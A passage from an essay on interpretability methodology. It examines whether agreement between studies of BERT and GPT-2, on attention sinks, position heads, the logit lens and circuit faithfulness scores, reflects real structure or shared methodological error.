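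The calculation also assumes that researchers publish their failures. If five independent groups look for the structure and publish only when they find it, at least two will report a real structure almost every time, but at least two will also report one that doesn't exist 47% of the time. Someone who knows only that two or more groups found the structure should then be 68% confident that it is real, which is less than the 75% from a single study that would have been published whatever its result.

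### Mistakes that both communities could make

BERT and GPT-2 have nearly the same parts and process similar texts, so people who study either one can make the same mistakes. In both, a token that serves only as an attention sink can look important, and a head that attends to tokens by position can look like one that attends by grammar.

Both communities also rely on attention maps, which don't show whether a later head depends on an earlier one, so two groups could agree about the map of a previous-token head and both misunderstand what the head is for.

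Gradients don't always solve this problem, as Elhage and colleagues point out. If a head gives a token the weight *a*, a small change in that token's score changes the weight by

a(1 − a) × change in score

The factor a(1 − a) is 0.25 when the weight is 0.5, but only about 0.01 when the weight is 0.99. When an induction head puts nearly all its attention on one token, a gradient with respect to the score can therefore make that token look unimportant, even though the head depends on it. Clark's gradients for [SEP] avoid this problem because they are taken with respect to the weight itself, not the score.

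Both communities also label neurons by the texts that activate them most. Geva and colleagues cite earlier uses of this method on both language and images, so the two communities partly inherited it from the same earlier work. The interpretability illusion in BERT suggests that two groups could give a neuron the same wrong label for the same reason.

Researchers tend to report the parts of a model that they can understand. Elhage and colleagues concentrated on attention heads because they made faster progress there. Gurnee and colleagues concede that their focus on a small set of neurons ignores the vast majority of the network's computation. This selection can make two partial accounts look more complete, and more alike, than they would if both groups had to explain a random sample of components, though it doesn't make the reported structures false.

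### When many explanations pass

Agreement on an explanation means less if many other explanations would have passed the same test. In their tiny two-input network, Méloux and colleagues counted 85 circuits that always gave the right answer. They then looked for ways to describe each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, and found an average of about 536 consistent descriptions per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

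They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for neurons that carry out its steps. A match between steps and neurons counted only if changing the neurons affected the output exactly as changing the corresponding steps would. With only two candidate algorithms, they found 159 such matches.

The problem was worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit descriptions rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, at least up to four tasks. Language models learn far more tasks, which might reduce the number of descriptions, but they are also much larger. Méloux and colleagues accept that their results may not carry over to language models, but argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears at scale needs to show why.

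Two groups could agree on an algorithm just because researchers tend to prefer simple algorithms and ones they already know. A network of the same depth could implement any of 56 formulas for this task, so two groups choosing at random would agree only once in 56 times. Because researchers don't choose at random, that figure may make their agreement seem more impressive than it is.

Some findings about transformers are much less exposed to this problem than others. If a head in BERT is measured putting more than half of its attention on the previous token, that measurement stays true whatever the head is for. The claim that GPT-2 picks "Mary" by finding the repeated name and discarding it is more exposed, because it is an explanation and a different algorithm might fit the same experiments. An explanation can still be useful without being unique if it correctly predicts what happens when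 someone changes the model.

### When the test prefers the wrong circuit

Researchers often judge a circuit by its faithfulness, or how well it reproduces the full model's output when they replace the signals from everything outside it. One version of the score is

faithfulness = −average KL(full model's output ‖ circuit's output)

In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the faithfulness score identifies the better of two circuits of equal size. They counted a circuit as better if it did better on new prompts, which for most tasks meant matching the full model's answer more often. They used four automatic methods to find circuits for four tasks in pretrained models, including indirect object identification. Depending on the method, the worse circuit scored as more faithful in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs.

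The choice of replacement signals also affects how reliable faithfulness scores are. For a task about comparing years, Geng and colleagues made pairs of circuits by editing a published one. The worse circuit scored higher on faithfulness in 4.4% of these pairs when the replacements came from other prompts, but in 53.4% when they were zeros. Researchers in both communities have often set parts of a model to zero, so they could easily share this kind of error.

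Using several scores didn't remove the problem. Geng and colleagues added two scores based on the gap between right and wrong answers. All three scores ranked the worse circuit higher in 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons between automatically found circuits, or 8.5%. If the other two scores were wrong as often as the first, but independently, the expected rate would be about 3%. Some overlap is to be expected because all three scores come from the same runs with the same replacement signals. Most of these shared errors were small. The higher-ranked circuit did worse on new prompts by five percentage points or more in only 144 of them.

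Geng and colleagues restored some of the original signals in 100 selected cases. In 96 of them, they found a set of signals that corrected the ranking, including on new prompts. This is good evidence that the replacement signals can cause the error, but weaker evidence about how often they do, because the search tried up to 50 sets per case.

Their standard for the better circuit can't directly identify the circuit that the intact model uses, because they also replaced outside signals when they measured performance on new prompts. But they ran the same comparisons on ten small models whose computations they already knew, and in some comparisons a worse circuit scored higher on faithfulness than the known one.

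### When shared error is unlikely

Two studies are much less likely to share an error if they differ in model, training task and method. Attention sinks are the best example. Clark and Kobayashi used gradients and vector lengths to study an encoder trained to fill in blanks. Xiao and colleagues removed the first tokens from the caches of decoders trained to predict the next token. It is hard to think of a single mistake that would produce both tiny gradients in BERT and a perplexity above 5,000 in Llama 2.

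Xiao and colleagues also tested their explanation by training a small model with a dedicated sink token at the start of every text. If surplus attention has to go somewhere, the model should learn to depend on that token. With only the latest 1,024 tokens in the cache, an ordinary model of the same size had a perplexity of 27.87, while the model trained with the sink token had a perplexity of 1,235. Keeping the sink token in the cache lowered the second figure to 18.01. The explanation correctly predicted a new model's behavior, which is better evidence than another attention map.

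Heads that follow position are another strong case because similar heads appear in image models, where no peculiarity of English text could explain them. Elhage and colleagues cite Cordonnier and colleagues, who found that heads in image models can attend to a fixed offset in two dimensions.

The agreement about the logit lens is weaker evidence than its separate origins suggest. Nostalgebraist and Geva et al. used the same projection on the same kind of model, so they would both be misled if a middle layer used different coordinates from the output. Later experiments that changed decoded words and observed the model's answers add more evidence than the second use of the projection.

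Researchers who know the earlier work can sometimes provide better evidence than those who don't. Because Gurnee and colleagues built on Bau's method, they could add the comparison with randomly mixed neurons. If they had unknowingly repeated the original method without this comparison, the two studies might have seemed to agree more, but the second would have been less informative.
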